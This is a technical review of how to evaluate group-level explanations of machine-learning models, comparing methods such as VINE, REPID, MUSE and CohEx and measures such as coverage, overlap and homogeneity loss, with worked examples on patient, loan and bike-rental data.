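# Evaluating Explanations of Groups of Predictions: Properties, Measures and the Missing Ground Truth

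## What a group-level explanation is and what has to be judged

A group-level explanation describes a set of cases and gives one account of how a machine-learning model treats all of them. A bank that screens loan applications with a model might learn that income decides the outcome for applicants under 30, while existing debt weighs more for older ones. Each of these statements covers many applicants but not all. Group-level explanations are also called cohort, regional, subgroup or groupwise explanations; Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) treat "regional" and "cohort" as synonyms in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. They are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. The field has no agreed definition of explainability or way of measuring it, as Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues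 (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, so anyone who receives a group-level explanation has to decide which of its properties to check.

### Between one prediction and the whole model

The model being explained is usually a black box, meaning it returns a prediction for any input but a person cannot follow how it got there. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) attributes this largely to the complexity of such models and the non-linear relationships in them. Many explanation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can handle any kind of model. They query the model with many inputs, compare the outputs and summarise the pattern.

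A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) illustrates the weakness of both with a model that predicts daily bike-share rentals. "Warm weather increases ridership" is a global explanation, but it may be false on days of heavy rain. "The temperature on this day added 60 rentals" is a local explanation, but it does not explain the predictions for other days. Collecting more local explanations does not help much, since reading ten of them from 100,000 records is not enough to debug a model. A group-level explanation might be that temperature raises ridership on weekends and has a smaller effect on weekdays.

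*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines global and local explanations so that they differ only in the region they cover. Let *f* be the black box and *T* a simple model, such as a short list of rules. *T* explains *f* on a region *A* of the input space if *T* has low error against *f* on *A* and is not complex. For a global explanation, *A* is the whole region on which people mean to use *f*. For a local explanation of a case *x\**, *A* is a ball around it, {*x* : *d*(*x*, *x\**) ≤ *r*}, where *d* is a distance and *r* a radius. The same definition works for a group if *A* is an intermediate region, such as all applicants under 30.

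Global explanations mislead most when the effect of one feature depends on another. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, simulate data in which the outcome changes with a feature *x*₂ at a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on the values of two other features. The four combinations are equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is correct for none of the cases and has the wrong sign for a quarter of them. This distortion is called aggregation bias. Splitting the data on one of the two other features reduces it, giving average slopes of 12 and −4. Splitting on both recovers the four true slopes, but the explanation then requires four statements instead of one.

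### Attributions, background data and counterfactuals

Most group-level methods start from local explanations. The most common kind is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Much of the work on groups uses LIME or SHAP to produce these lists. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

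*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the average prediction, the best guess when nothing is known about the case. It then reveals the case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because this change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. These averages are the features' attributions, and they add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction for the case and the average prediction.

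Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so SHAP hides a feature by replacing its value with values from other cases, called the background data. The choice of those cases can greatly change the result. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution of feature *j* is *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*x*ⱼ]), where *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight and E[*x*ⱼ] is its average in the background data. Suppose a credit model adds half a point per year of age and the applicant is 25. Against a background of all applicants, with an average age of 45, age contributes 0.5 × (25 − 45) = −10 points. Against a background of applicants under 30, with an average age of 24, it contributes +0.5. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the applicant with all applicants and the second only with those under 30. LIME's results similarly depend on the altered copies it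 makes, which may fall outside the group being explained.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output, and it does not use attributions. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 5,000 more a year. State and colleagues trace its use in explainable AI to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, whose method searches for an input *x′* that is close to the original case and for which *f*(*x′*) is close to the desired output. A group counterfactual prescribes one change, or a small set of changes, for many people. One example in *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) combines a change of country with two more steps of education.

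### The patient example

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) motivates group-level explanation with a small synthetic problem. Each patient has two features, age and the fraction of family members who have a certain disease, and the risk rises with both. The model is a decision tree of depth two, so it makes each prediction after at most two yes-or-no tests. The explanation method treats the tree as a black box. Meng and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the smallest change in that feature that flips the prediction, with a smaller change meaning a more important feature.

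In an example with invented thresholds, the tree predicts disease for everyone over 32, and for younger patients only if more than 70% of their family members have the disease.

| Patient | Prediction | Change in age that flips it | Change in family history that flips it | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, family 0.6 | no disease | about +7 years | about +0.1 | both |
| Age 25, family 0.1 | no disease | about +7 years | about +0.6 | age only |
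| Age 60, family 0.3 | disease | −28 years | none | neither |

These three patients represent the three groups in the paper: young patients with a strong family history, for whom both features matter; young or middle-aged patients with a weak family history, for whom only age matters; and older patients, for whom changing either feature does not easily change the prediction.

In the global view of the same model, age is more important than family history. A doctor who relied on it would neglect family history for the patients whose prediction it can change. The local view, a plot of every patient's two importance values, contains the variation but doesn't show which sort of patient has which values. The three groups are a convenient reading, but others are possible. Under the invented thresholds, changing family history alone flips the prediction for a 25-year-old with a family fraction of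 0.8, who fits none of the three groups. When Meng and colleagues ran their own method with four groups, they found a region where family history was the more important feature.

### Two parts that depend on each other

A group-level explanation has two parts, the definition of the group and the explanation attached to it. Britton lists a succinct description of the region and a description of the model's behaviour there as separate criteria, and accepts a method that meets only one. But a reader needs both to apply the explanation to a new case. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, point out that if a group is only a list of past cases, nobody can tell which explanation to use for the next one. Their method, applied to a model of cars' fuel consumption, found and described four groups, including American cars with large cylinder values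 (43 per cent of the data) and American cars with small ones (19 per cent). The cylinder feature affected the prediction in the first group and hardly at all in the second, so a user who picked the wrong group would misjudge the feature's effect.

The definition of the group also changes the explanation. Suppose a model multiplies feature A by 4 when feature B is positive and ignores A otherwise, a simplified version of a case in *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026). Suppose also that the features are independent, that B is positive in half of the background data, and that the input to be explained has a negative B and a value of A three units above average. If SHAP adds A before B, the expected prediction rises by 4 × 3 × ½ = 6; if it adds A after B, the prediction does not change. SHAP averages the two and attributes 3 to A, although the model does not use A for this input.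 If the background data come only from the group where B is negative, the attribution is 0. Amoukou and Brunel consider the nonzero attribution a defect of SHAP. It is a poor description of what the model does inside the group, though it could be defended as a comparison with the whole population.

The groups also depend on the explanations, because a good group is one whose members have similar explanations, and new attributions may call for new groups. Meng and colleagues conclude that one cannot settle the groups first and explain them afterwards, so their method alternates between the two steps. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, let the user choose the features that define the groups, so that a doctor can ask how a model for depression treats patients with different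 smoking and exercise habits. The doctor may have good reason to insist on those groups even if their members have little in common.

### The main forms

Methods differ in how they draw the groups and in what they attach to them.

- VINE clusters curves that trace each case's prediction as one feature varies, and CohEx clusters the cases themselves and gives each cluster the average of its members' attributions.
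- REPID grows a decision tree whose branches separate cases on which a chosen feature has different effects, and GADGET, the method of Herbinger and colleagues in their 2023 paper, extends this to several features at once.
- GIME, the method of Gao and colleagues, learns a few simple linear models together with the region where each one applies.
- MUSE, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, produces nested rules, in which the outer conditions describe a subgroup and the inner ones reproduce the model's decisions within it.
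- GLANCE looks for a small number of changes that would reverse the decision for as many rejected people as possible, and one of its two versions assigns a single change to each described subgroup.

Other methods are hybrids. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), for example, starts from LIME explanations of single cases and merges them step by step into a tree, so a reader can choose the level of detail.

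### The properties to check

Meng and colleagues list five properties and compare how each applies to global, group-level and local explanations. The table below follows theirs, with the question each property answers. They call homogeneity "generalizability".

| Property | Question | Global | Group-level | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | How close are the cases' own local explanations to the shared one? | across the whole model | within each group | does not apply |
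| Conciseness | How much does a reader have to take in? | most concise | adjustable | least concise |
| Disjoint groups | Do the groups occupy separate regions? | does not apply | applies | does not apply |
| Locality | Does the explanation depend only on the model's behaviour inside the group? | does not apply | applies | does not apply |
| Stability | Does the result survive small changes? | changes to the model | changes to the model and to the groups | changes to the model |

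Disjointness and locality appear only in the middle column, so tests designed for local or global explanations do not suffice for groups. The entry for locality is debatable, because Amoukou and Brunel object that explanations of single predictions draw on the model's behaviour elsewhere. Homogeneity and conciseness conflict, since putting each prediction in its own group makes every group perfectly homogeneous but produces as many groups as there are predictions.

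The list also leaves out some things a user would want to know. Homogeneity compares a group's explanation with the base explainer's output, so if LIME is wrong about every member in the same way, the group will still score very well. Fidelity more directly checks faithfulness, the general property of describing what the model really does, by measuring how well the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, especially on new cases. Coverage is the share of cases that have any explanation at all. For a group counterfactual, the first thing to check is effectiveness, the share of the group whose decision the recommended change reverses.

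An evaluation also has to settle what to compare an explanation with when there is no ground truth, that is, no known correct explanation. Amoukou and Brunel hold that feature importance has no ground truth because several definitions of it are in use. Two of these definitions give very different results for the 60-year-old patient. Measured by the smallest change that flips the prediction, neither feature matters much. SHAP instead compares the prediction for this patient, which is 1, with the average prediction. If half of the background patients are over 32 and 30 per cent of the younger ones have a family fraction above 0.7, that average is 0.65, and SHAP credits age with +0.425 and family history with −0.075.

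## Checking the groups: number, coverage, overlap and description

An evaluator can check the group definitions without knowing any correct explanation. Using only the group descriptions and a set of cases, the evaluator can count how many cases fit each description and how many fit none, and measure how much a reader has to take in.

### Groups, rules and conditions

A MUSE explanation is a set of nested rules of the form (*q*, *s*, *c*), where the outer part *q* describes a group, *s* is the inner part and *c* is the label for cases that satisfy both. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure the set's complexity with several counts, including the number of rules, called size, and the number of distinct groups. Maximum width is the largest number of conditions in any single *q* or *s*. The number of predicates is the total number of conditions, summed over the rules.

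Suppose one group is "smokes and is over 50", with three inner rules of one condition each, and another is "under 30", with two inner rules of two conditions each. The size is 5, the number of groups is 2 and the maximum width is 2. The number of predicates is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 2) = 15, because the group description is counted again for every inner rule. A page that prints each description once would show ten conditions, so this measure overstates how much people have to read.

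In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules, five groups and a width of seven. They let the user set these limits because the right values depend on the application.

### Coverage and overlap

Suppose rule A covers 50 of 100 cases, rule B covers 40, and 15 cases fall under both. Together they cover 50 + 40 − 15 = 75 cases. The other 25 have no explanation, and the 15 under both rules are ambiguous because they have two.

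MUSE's measure of coverage, called cover, is the count of 75. Its measure of ambiguity is

rule overlap = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ overlap(*i*, *j*),

where overlap(*i*, *j*) is the number of cases that satisfy both rules. The sum includes the pair (A, B) and also the pair (B, A), so the formula gives 30. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the measure as the number of additional rationales beyond the first, which would be 15. Doubling does no harm when every method gets the same treatment, but with more rules the two readings drift apart. A case under three rules has two surplus rationales and adds six to the formula. The share of ambiguous cases, 15 per cent here, is easier to interpret.

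Coverage and overlap both apply to *q* and *s* together, so a 60-year-old smoker who meets none of the inner conditions belongs to a described group but still counts as uncovered. The overlap formula also does not use the labels, so two rules that agree about a patient add as much to the overlap as two that contradict each other. Contradictions are the more serious fault, and it would help to count them separately.

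Most methods have a convention for cases that match no description or more than one. MUSE gives an uncovered case the model's most common label among the uncovered training cases, and when several rules cover a case, it uses the one that agrees with the model most often. In VINE, Britton uses the global curve for a case that matches no description and averages the predictions when several match. These conventions let an evaluator score every case, but they can hide poor coverage. If the model gives 23 of 25 uncovered cases the same label, using that label as the default matches the model on 92 per cent of them without explaining any.

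MUSE's search maximises a weighted sum of five terms. One is cover, and the other four shrink as the explanation gains predicates, overlapping rules, features shared between outer and inner parts, or disagreements with the model. All five are raw counts, so equal weights do not make them equally important. With equal weights, adding a rule with three predicates raises the sum if the rule covers four new cases without causing overlap or disagreement, even in a dataset of 33,000 patients.

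Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore tune the weights on a held-out 5 per cent of the data. They lower the weights step by step and stop when coverage would fall below 95 per cent or more than 5 per cent of cases would fall under several rules. They also limit disagreement with the model. The two-rule example above misses the coverage and overlap limits by a wide margin. On real data MUSE reached coverage of 95 to 98 per cent and overlap of 1 to 2 per cent, roughly what the tuning required.

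Neither measure can be computed for a collection of LIME explanations, because nothing specifies which linear model applies to which part of the input space. Lakkaraju and colleagues left LIME out of this comparison for that reason. By contrast, some methods assign every possible input to a group, even a 130-year-old patient. Their coverage is 100 per cent by construction, but this is not evidence that the explanation holds for unusual cases.

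### Small groups and near-duplicates

*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) sets three limits before the search begins: the system, ExDis, returns at most *k* subpopulations, each must contain a minimum share of the data, called its support, and no two may be too similar. ExDis looks for subpopulations in which some factor affects two kinds of people differently. For example, the factor might affect the pay of data analysts more than that of software developers. ExDis explains differences in data, while the other methods explain a model, but its limits suit either purpose.

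The similarity measure is the Jaccard index, the number of cases in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For rules A and B it is 15/75 = 0.2. The index can be low even when a small group lies entirely inside a large one. If rule C covers five cases, all of which A also covers, the index is only 5/50 = 0.1, although every case under C is ambiguous. Dividing the shared cases by the size of the smaller group instead gives 100 per cent, which shows the full overlap.

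No minimum group size suits every use. Blau and Fariha note that 1 per cent of transactions is often enough to act on in retail, while rare patterns can be important in medicine. They suggest starting with a high threshold and lowering it gradually. MUSE also uses 1 per cent, but applies it to each candidate *q* and *s* separately. Among 33,000 patients, each candidate must hold for at least 330, but a rule that combines a *q* and an *s* may apply to only about three if the two are independent.

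An average over very few members is unreliable, and tiny groups also make the number of groups misleading. Meng and colleagues ran several methods on 200 images of handwritten sevens and nines and asked for four groups. Three of VINE's four groups contained very few images, so the method produced something close to a single global explanation. Any evaluation should therefore report the group sizes along with the number of groups.

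### Descriptions written after the groups

VINE forms its groups first and then describes each one briefly, so the description may not match the members. Each description is a single test, such as "temperature above 20", found by fitting a one-split decision tree to separate the cluster from all other cases. Britton also merges two clusters when their tests use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by at most 5 per cent of the feature's range. To check that the tests were not just fitting noise, Britton repeated the procedure on randomly drawn clusters, and the descriptions were far less accurate.

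Work on explaining clusters has more exact measures for this. Ofek (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, describes each cluster by a list of conditions and asks two things of it. One is the share of the cluster's members that satisfy the description. Ofek calls this coverage, but it concerns a single group, whereas MUSE's cover concerns the whole set of rules. The other is the separation error:

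separation error = (outsiders that satisfy the description) / (all cases that satisfy it).

In Ofek's example, a cluster has 373 members, and 370 of them satisfy a description with three conditions on age, education and relationship. Another 20 people from other clusters also satisfy it. The description covers 99 per cent of the members (370/373), and its separation error, the share of matches that come from other clusters, is 5 per cent (20/390). Because the error is a proportion, small groups are harder to describe well. For a group of 20, the same 20 outsiders would make up half of all matches.

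Ofek also scores conciseness, as 1 divided by the number of conditions, and averages the three measures after subtracting the separation error from 1. The description above scores (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.33)/3 = 0.76. A shorter one with two conditions, which catches 95 per cent of the members with an error of 4 per cent, scores 0.80. The average favours brevity so strongly that a description with one condition would beat both, scoring 0.82, even if it caught only 60 per cent of the members with an error of 15 per cent. Ofek avoids such results by also setting minimum standards for each measure, and anyone who uses the average should do the same.

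### Separate regions, centroids and trees

Meng and colleagues require the groups to occupy disjoint regions of the input space, because otherwise it is difficult to say what a group represents. They object that VINE clusters cases on their explanations alone, so two cases with very different features may be put in the same group because their explanations happen to be similar.

In the patient example, this can happen on either side of the age threshold of 32. Among patients with a family fraction of 0.1, a 25-year-old would have to be seven years older for the prediction to change, and a 39-year-old seven years younger. Family history matters little or not at all for either. A method that compares only the importance of age and family history would put these two patients in the same group. A 30-year-old would have to be only two years older, so age matters more for that patient, who may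 go into a different group. The first group then consists of two age bands with another group between them.

No patient in this example belongs to two groups, so counting shared members would not reveal a problem. The problem is that describing the group requires an "or", which VINE's single test cannot express. It is debatable whether such a group is bad. "Aged about 25 or about 39" is short enough to understand, and a method that requires each group to be one connected region has to list the same explanation twice. But with many features, a group can have many more scattered pieces, and the requirement makes more sense.

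CohEx meets it by giving each group a centroid, a point in the input space, and assigning every case to the nearest one. The regions cannot overlap, and any new case has a group. Putting the groups into words is harder. Suppose two centroids lie at age 30 with a family fraction of 0.2 and at age 50 with a fraction of 0.6, and that the method divides age by 100 to put both features on a similar scale. A patient then belongs to the first group if

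age/100 + 2 × family fraction < 1.2.

With a dozen features, the formula has a dozen terms. It also depends on the units. If age stays in years, the condition becomes age + 0.02 × family fraction < 40.008, and family history has almost no effect on it. Meng and colleagues describe their bike-rental groups by listing the features on which each group is most uniform or furthest from average. Such a profile helps a reader picture a group but does not determine what belongs to it.

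Ofek asked 12 people with a background in computing to rate different descriptions of the same clusters from 1 to 7. Descriptions by a central data point averaged 1.7, and Cluster-Explorer's rules averaged 5.92. The gap is very large, although the comparison somewhat favoured the rules, because participants saw how many cluster members each rule covered and how many outsiders it included, but had no such figures for the central points.

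Tree methods such as REPID also produce disjoint regions that cover every case, and the path to each group serves as its description, with at most *d* conditions in a tree of depth *d*. But each split uses only one feature, so a tree can only approximate the sloping boundary above with a staircase of small steps, each of which adds a group.

Trees also do less well at describing groups drawn by another method. When Ofek fitted trees of up to five levels to existing clusters, the average separation error was 0.61, compared with 0.08 for Cluster-Explorer's rules. The rules did especially well on clusters from k-means, which assigns cases to the nearest centroid, as CohEx does. This suggests a compromise in which centroids define the groups and rules describe them approximately. But groups assigned by the rules may overlap, so a reader who applies the rules needs to know the separation error.

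### CohEx's penalty for extra groups

To keep the number of groups down, CohEx adds a penalty to its homogeneity error, the average squared distance between members' attributions and their group's explanation:

penalty = λ · √(max((*k* − *k\**)/|*X*|, 0)).

Here *k* is the number of groups, *k\** the number the user expects, |*X*| the number of cases, and λ a weight. With eight groups, an expected four and 400 cases, the penalty is λ · √(4/400) = 0.1λ. The fifth group alone adds 0.05λ, as much as the next three together, so the first extra group is penalised most. The penalty also shrinks as the dataset grows. With 40,000 cases, the same four extra groups add only 0.01λ, although a reader still has eight groups to take in.

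Choosing λ is awkward because the homogeneity error depends on the units of the attributions. CohEx's error was 0.0006 on the patient data with LIME and 0.32 on the bike-rental data with SHAP. With λ = 1, a penalty of 0.1 would be more than 150 times the first error but less than a third of the second.

Below *k\** the penalty is zero, so it doesn't favor an explanation with two groups over one with four. The formula has the same form as one in *Supervised Clustering* (Eick, Zeidat and Zhao, 2005), where a zero penalty makes more sense. That paper looks for clusters whose members all belong to one class, and it uses the number of classes in place of *k\**. With fewer clusters than classes, at least one cluster must mix classes, so there is no reason to reward having fewer. In CohEx, *k\** is only the number of groups the user expects, and a simpler explanation that fits equally well should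 score better.

Eick and colleagues show the penalty affecting the search. On 150 iris flowers of three species, their search reached nine clusters with a purity of 98.7 per cent, then removed three without losing purity, which lowered the combined score from 0.033 to 0.027. Meng and colleagues do not show this for CohEx. In their main comparison, every method produced the expected four groups, so the penalty was always zero. It was also zero in an additional experiment that varied *k\**, because CohEx always returned exactly the expected number. Their results compare homogeneity at a fixed number of groups and do not test the trade-off with conciseness.

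### Choosing the number from a curve

A more common approach is to run the method with several numbers of groups and plot the error. The error may measure homogeneity or, as with GIME, how well the explanation predicts the model's output. Meng and colleagues plot homogeneity for the patient data, and the methods rank in the same order at every number of groups. CohEx's error falls fastest but varies more between runs when there are many groups.

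The lowest point of such a curve is a poor guide to the number of groups, because if the attributions stay fixed and the method may group them freely, adding a group can always reduce the error until each case has its own. Many analysts instead look for an "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, objects that an elbow appears even in data without any groups, and that its position depends on the scaling of the axes and the range of the plot. Eight published formulas for finding the elbow all failed on evenly spread data, reporting between four and six groups, and none found the right number in a dataset with 25 groups.

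Schubert's alternative compares the error with what one would expect if there were no further groups to find. In that case, the error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. For a large dataset, the expected error at *k* groups is the smallest value of *j* × error(*j*) over all *j* below *k*, divided by *k*. The score is the square root of the ratio of actual to expected error. A score clearly below 1 means that the additional groups reduced the error more than they would on evenly spread data. The table applies this to two invented curves.

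| Groups | Error, grouped data | Expected error | Score | Error, evenly spread data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 1.10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 33.3 | 0.77 | 33.3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1.03 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 1.04 | 20 | 1.00 |

In the first dataset, only the step to three groups beats the baseline. The curve for the second dataset also bends, falling by 50, then 17, then 8. A viewer could easily see an elbow at two or three groups, but the score does not support splitting the data at all.

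The 1/*k* baseline can be too strict when there are many features. Schubert mentions an older proposal that the error on evenly spread data falls as 1/*k*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. This equals 1/*k* for two features, but with ten features, four groups would still leave about 76 per cent of the original error, so real groups could easily fail to beat the 1/*k* baseline of 25 per cent. Another problem with CohEx is that it recalculates the attributions whenever the groups change, so each point on its curve measures distances between a different set of attributions. An improvement smaller than the variation between runs is a weak reason to add a group.

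Even a good criterion may support more than one number of groups. In Schubert's dataset with 25 clusters, the largest improvement came at eight groups, which separated the main structures, and the last worthwhile improvement came at 25. A manager who wants an overview might prefer eight groups, while an engineer looking for faults might prefer 25.

### Group count and mental effort

The number of groups is easy to count, but it is a crude measure of how hard an explanation is to use. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured difficulty more directly. They gave each of 33 people one of three kinds of explanation of a depression model and asked five questions about what the model would predict for particular patients. People using MUSE's nested rules answered 94.5 per cent of questions correctly, taking an average of 160 seconds per question. For interpretable decision sets, which are unordered lists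 of rules without nesting, the figures were 89.2 per cent and 231 seconds. For Bayesian decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all earlier ones fail, they were 83.7 per cent and 369 seconds.

The decision lists have perfect coverage and no overlap by design, yet people were slowest and least accurate with them, probably because readers must rule out the first nine rules before using the tenth. The flat decision sets balanced the number of rules against agreement with the model about as well as MUSE did, but needed longer rules. At about 80 per cent agreement, MUSE averaged ten conditions per rule and the alternatives at least 20. Nesting and shorter rules may both have helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

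In a second test, 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE explanations whose groups were defined by the features mentioned in each question. For a question about a smoker who did not exercise, smoking and exercise defined the groups. Accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent, and the average time fell by about half, to 78 seconds. The samples are small, but the size of the difference suggests that the choice of features can matter as much as the number of groups.

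## Measuring how well the explanation fits each member's own explanation

A group can have a clear description and a sensible size but still contain people for whom the same feature affects the model's output in opposite directions. Suppose the base explainer gives income an attribution of +4 for two of a group's four loan applicants and −4 for the other two. The average is 0, which suggests that income has no influence, although it affects all four scores. This is aggregation bias within a single group. Averaging the absolute values would give 4, which shows that income matters but hides the difference in direction.

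A measure of homogeneity would detect this. It uses only the local explanations that most group-level methods already compute, so it needs no ground truth. Meng and colleagues describe it as the most common way to assess such methods.

### CohEx's loss

CohEx's homogeneity error, or loss, has this formula:

loss = (1/|*X*|) Σⱼ Σ_{*x* in *X*ⱼ} ‖*w*(*x*) − *e*ⱼ‖².

Here |*X*| is the number of cases, *X*ⱼ is the *j*th group, *w*(*x*) is the list of attributions for member *x*, and *e*ⱼ is the group's explanation, the average of its members' lists. The term with double bars is the sum of the squared differences across features. With all four applicants in one group, *e* is 0 and each squared distance is 16, so the loss is 64/4 = 16. With the two pairs in separate groups, the explanations are +4 and −4 and the loss is 0. The square root of the loss is easier to interpret because it has the same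 units as the attributions.

Features with large attributions dominate the sum. If age had attributions of +0.4 and −0.4 in the same group, it would add only 0.16 to the loss of 16, and the variation in its direction would also be easy to miss. Reporting the loss separately for each feature solves this.

A high loss does not always mean that the model treats the members differently. In the credit model that adds half a point per year of age, four applicants aged 25, 35, 45 and 55 have SHAP attributions for age of −7.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +7.5 relative to their average age of 40. The loss is 31.25, even though "each year adds half a point" is exactly right for all four. A single rule may also explain the income example, where the attributions are +4 for high earners and −4 for low earners. If so, splitting the group by income would reduce the loss to 0, but a reader who saw that income "lowers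 the score" for low earners might wrongly conclude that they would do better by earning less.

### Comparing whole curves

Effect curves of the kind that VINE clusters, one for each case, avoid this problem. In the credit model, all four applicants have parallel lines with the same slope. REPID first centres each curve by subtracting its own mean, so that only the shape counts, and then compares the curves with their average:

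loss(*G*) = Σₖ Σ_{*i* in *G*} (*c*ᵢ(*v*ₖ) − *c̄*(*v*ₖ))².

Here *c*ᵢ(*v*ₖ) is member *i*'s centred curve at the *k*th value of the feature, and *c̄* is the average of the centred curves in group *G*. For the four applicants, this loss is 0.

Centring matters when other features raise or lower the whole curve. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model close to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂. Suppose case A has *x*₂ = 0.5 and *x*₃ = 0.8, and case B has *x*₂ = −0.5 and *x*₃ = −0.8.

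| *x*₁ | Curve A | Curve B | A centred | B centred | Centred average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The centred curves differ from their average by 0.5 at each end, so the loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Without centring, the loss would be about 11, mostly because curve A lies higher, which is unrelated to the effect of *x*₁. Herbinger and colleagues prove in *REPID* that the centred loss depends only on interactions, meaning how much other features change the effect of the feature being studied. If the loss is 0, the group's centred curve exactly matches every member's centred curve.

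GADGET applies the same loss to other kinds of local effects. When it uses SHAP values, it fits a curve through the group's values and measures each member's distance from that curve. Members with different incomes can therefore have different attributions without increasing the loss, as long as those attributions lie on the curve.

### Two analyses of bike rentals

In *fmeffects*, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) use a single number per case instead of a curve. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and calculated how much each day's prediction would change if the day were 5°C warmer. The average change was +307 rentals, but the standard deviation was 611, and on one 8°C day the change was +2,699. A decision tree then split the days at about 16°C. The average change was +728 on cooler days (standard deviation 437) and −196 on warmer days (standard deviation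 355).

The three averages imply that about 54 per cent of the days were in the cooler group. It follows that the split removed about 57 per cent of the variance, which is the squared standard deviation and corresponds to CohEx's loss. The standard deviation itself fell by only 34 per cent, from 611 to a combined 402. Both ways of reporting the reduction are correct, so an evaluation should specify which one it uses.

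The effects still vary a good deal within each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve in each group, 5°C of extra warmth would raise predicted rentals on about 29 per cent of the warmer days, although the group's explanation is that warmth lowers them. The cooler group's explanation would have the wrong sign on only about 5 per cent of its days.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that measures heterogeneity, or how much individual curves differ from the average curve, in the units of the model's output. In a model of hourly rentals, the heterogeneity for hour of the day was 96 rentals. The spread of the average curve was 122, so individual curves differed from the average almost as much as the average varied over the day. The model predicts two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days, and the average curve blends the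 two patterns. Splitting the data by whether the day was a working day, and then by temperature or year, reduced the heterogeneity to 55.

Effector accepts a split only if it reduces heterogeneity and noticeably improves fidelity, which is how well the curves together reproduce the model's output. It rejected a split of the curve for the year because the split for the hour had already captured the same interaction.

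### Explainers that make the loss look good

A base explainer that returned the same attributions for every case would have a loss of 0 for any model and any grouping. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Meng and colleagues tested GALE, an earlier method that reweights LIME's attributions according to how homogeneous each feature is. When there are only two features, GALE always sets the attribution of the less homogeneous one to zero. The model for the patient data has two features, so adding GALE to REPID produced an explanation that ignored one of them. This still reduced the loss from 0.0012 to 0.0005, the lowest of any method and slightly below CohEx's 0.0006.

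With SHAP as the base explainer, VINE and REPID both had a loss of 0.0000 on the same data, but several of their groups had the same explanation. Löwe and colleagues list differences between groups as a separate requirement, which is easy to check by comparing the groups' explanations.

The loss depends on the units of the attributions, so losses from different base explainers are not comparable. Meng and colleagues' results for the bike-rental data show this. They adapted REPID to use the same attributions as the other methods.

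| Method | Loss with SHAP | Loss with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.059 |
| CohEx's clustering with attributions computed once | 0.48 | 0.090 |
| VINE | 0.66 | 0.074 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 0.075 |

The losses are roughly five to fifteen times larger with SHAP than with LIME, but this does not mean that LIME describes the model better. The method in the second row also changes rank, from second with SHAP to last with LIME.

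Part of such a difference can come from how a method divides interactions between features. In one of GADGET's examples, the prediction has a slope of +3 or −3 in one feature, depending on the sign of another. Individual curves show the full slope, while SHAP gives half of the interaction to each feature and shows slopes of +1.5 and −1.5. The squared distances are therefore a quarter as large with SHAP, for the same model and data.

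### Normalising and comparing with chance

Dividing by the total variance removes the scale. The result has the same form as the *R*² of ordinary regression:

*R*² = 1 − (loss with the groups)/(loss with everyone in one group).

*R*² is 1 − 0/16 = 1 for the four applicants and 0.57 for the split of the bike-rental days. Herbinger and colleagues use this measure in GADGET. In the example with slopes of +3 and −3, one split gives an *R*² of 0.986 for the feature's individual curves, so two regional curves describe almost everything that the nearly flat global curve does not show.

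For a constant explainer, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so it no longer yields a perfect score. But an explainer whose attributions are 1.00 for half of the cases and 1.01 for the rest can still reach an *R*² of 1, even though the difference between the two values is trivial. The raw loss, in understandable units, should therefore accompany the normalised loss.

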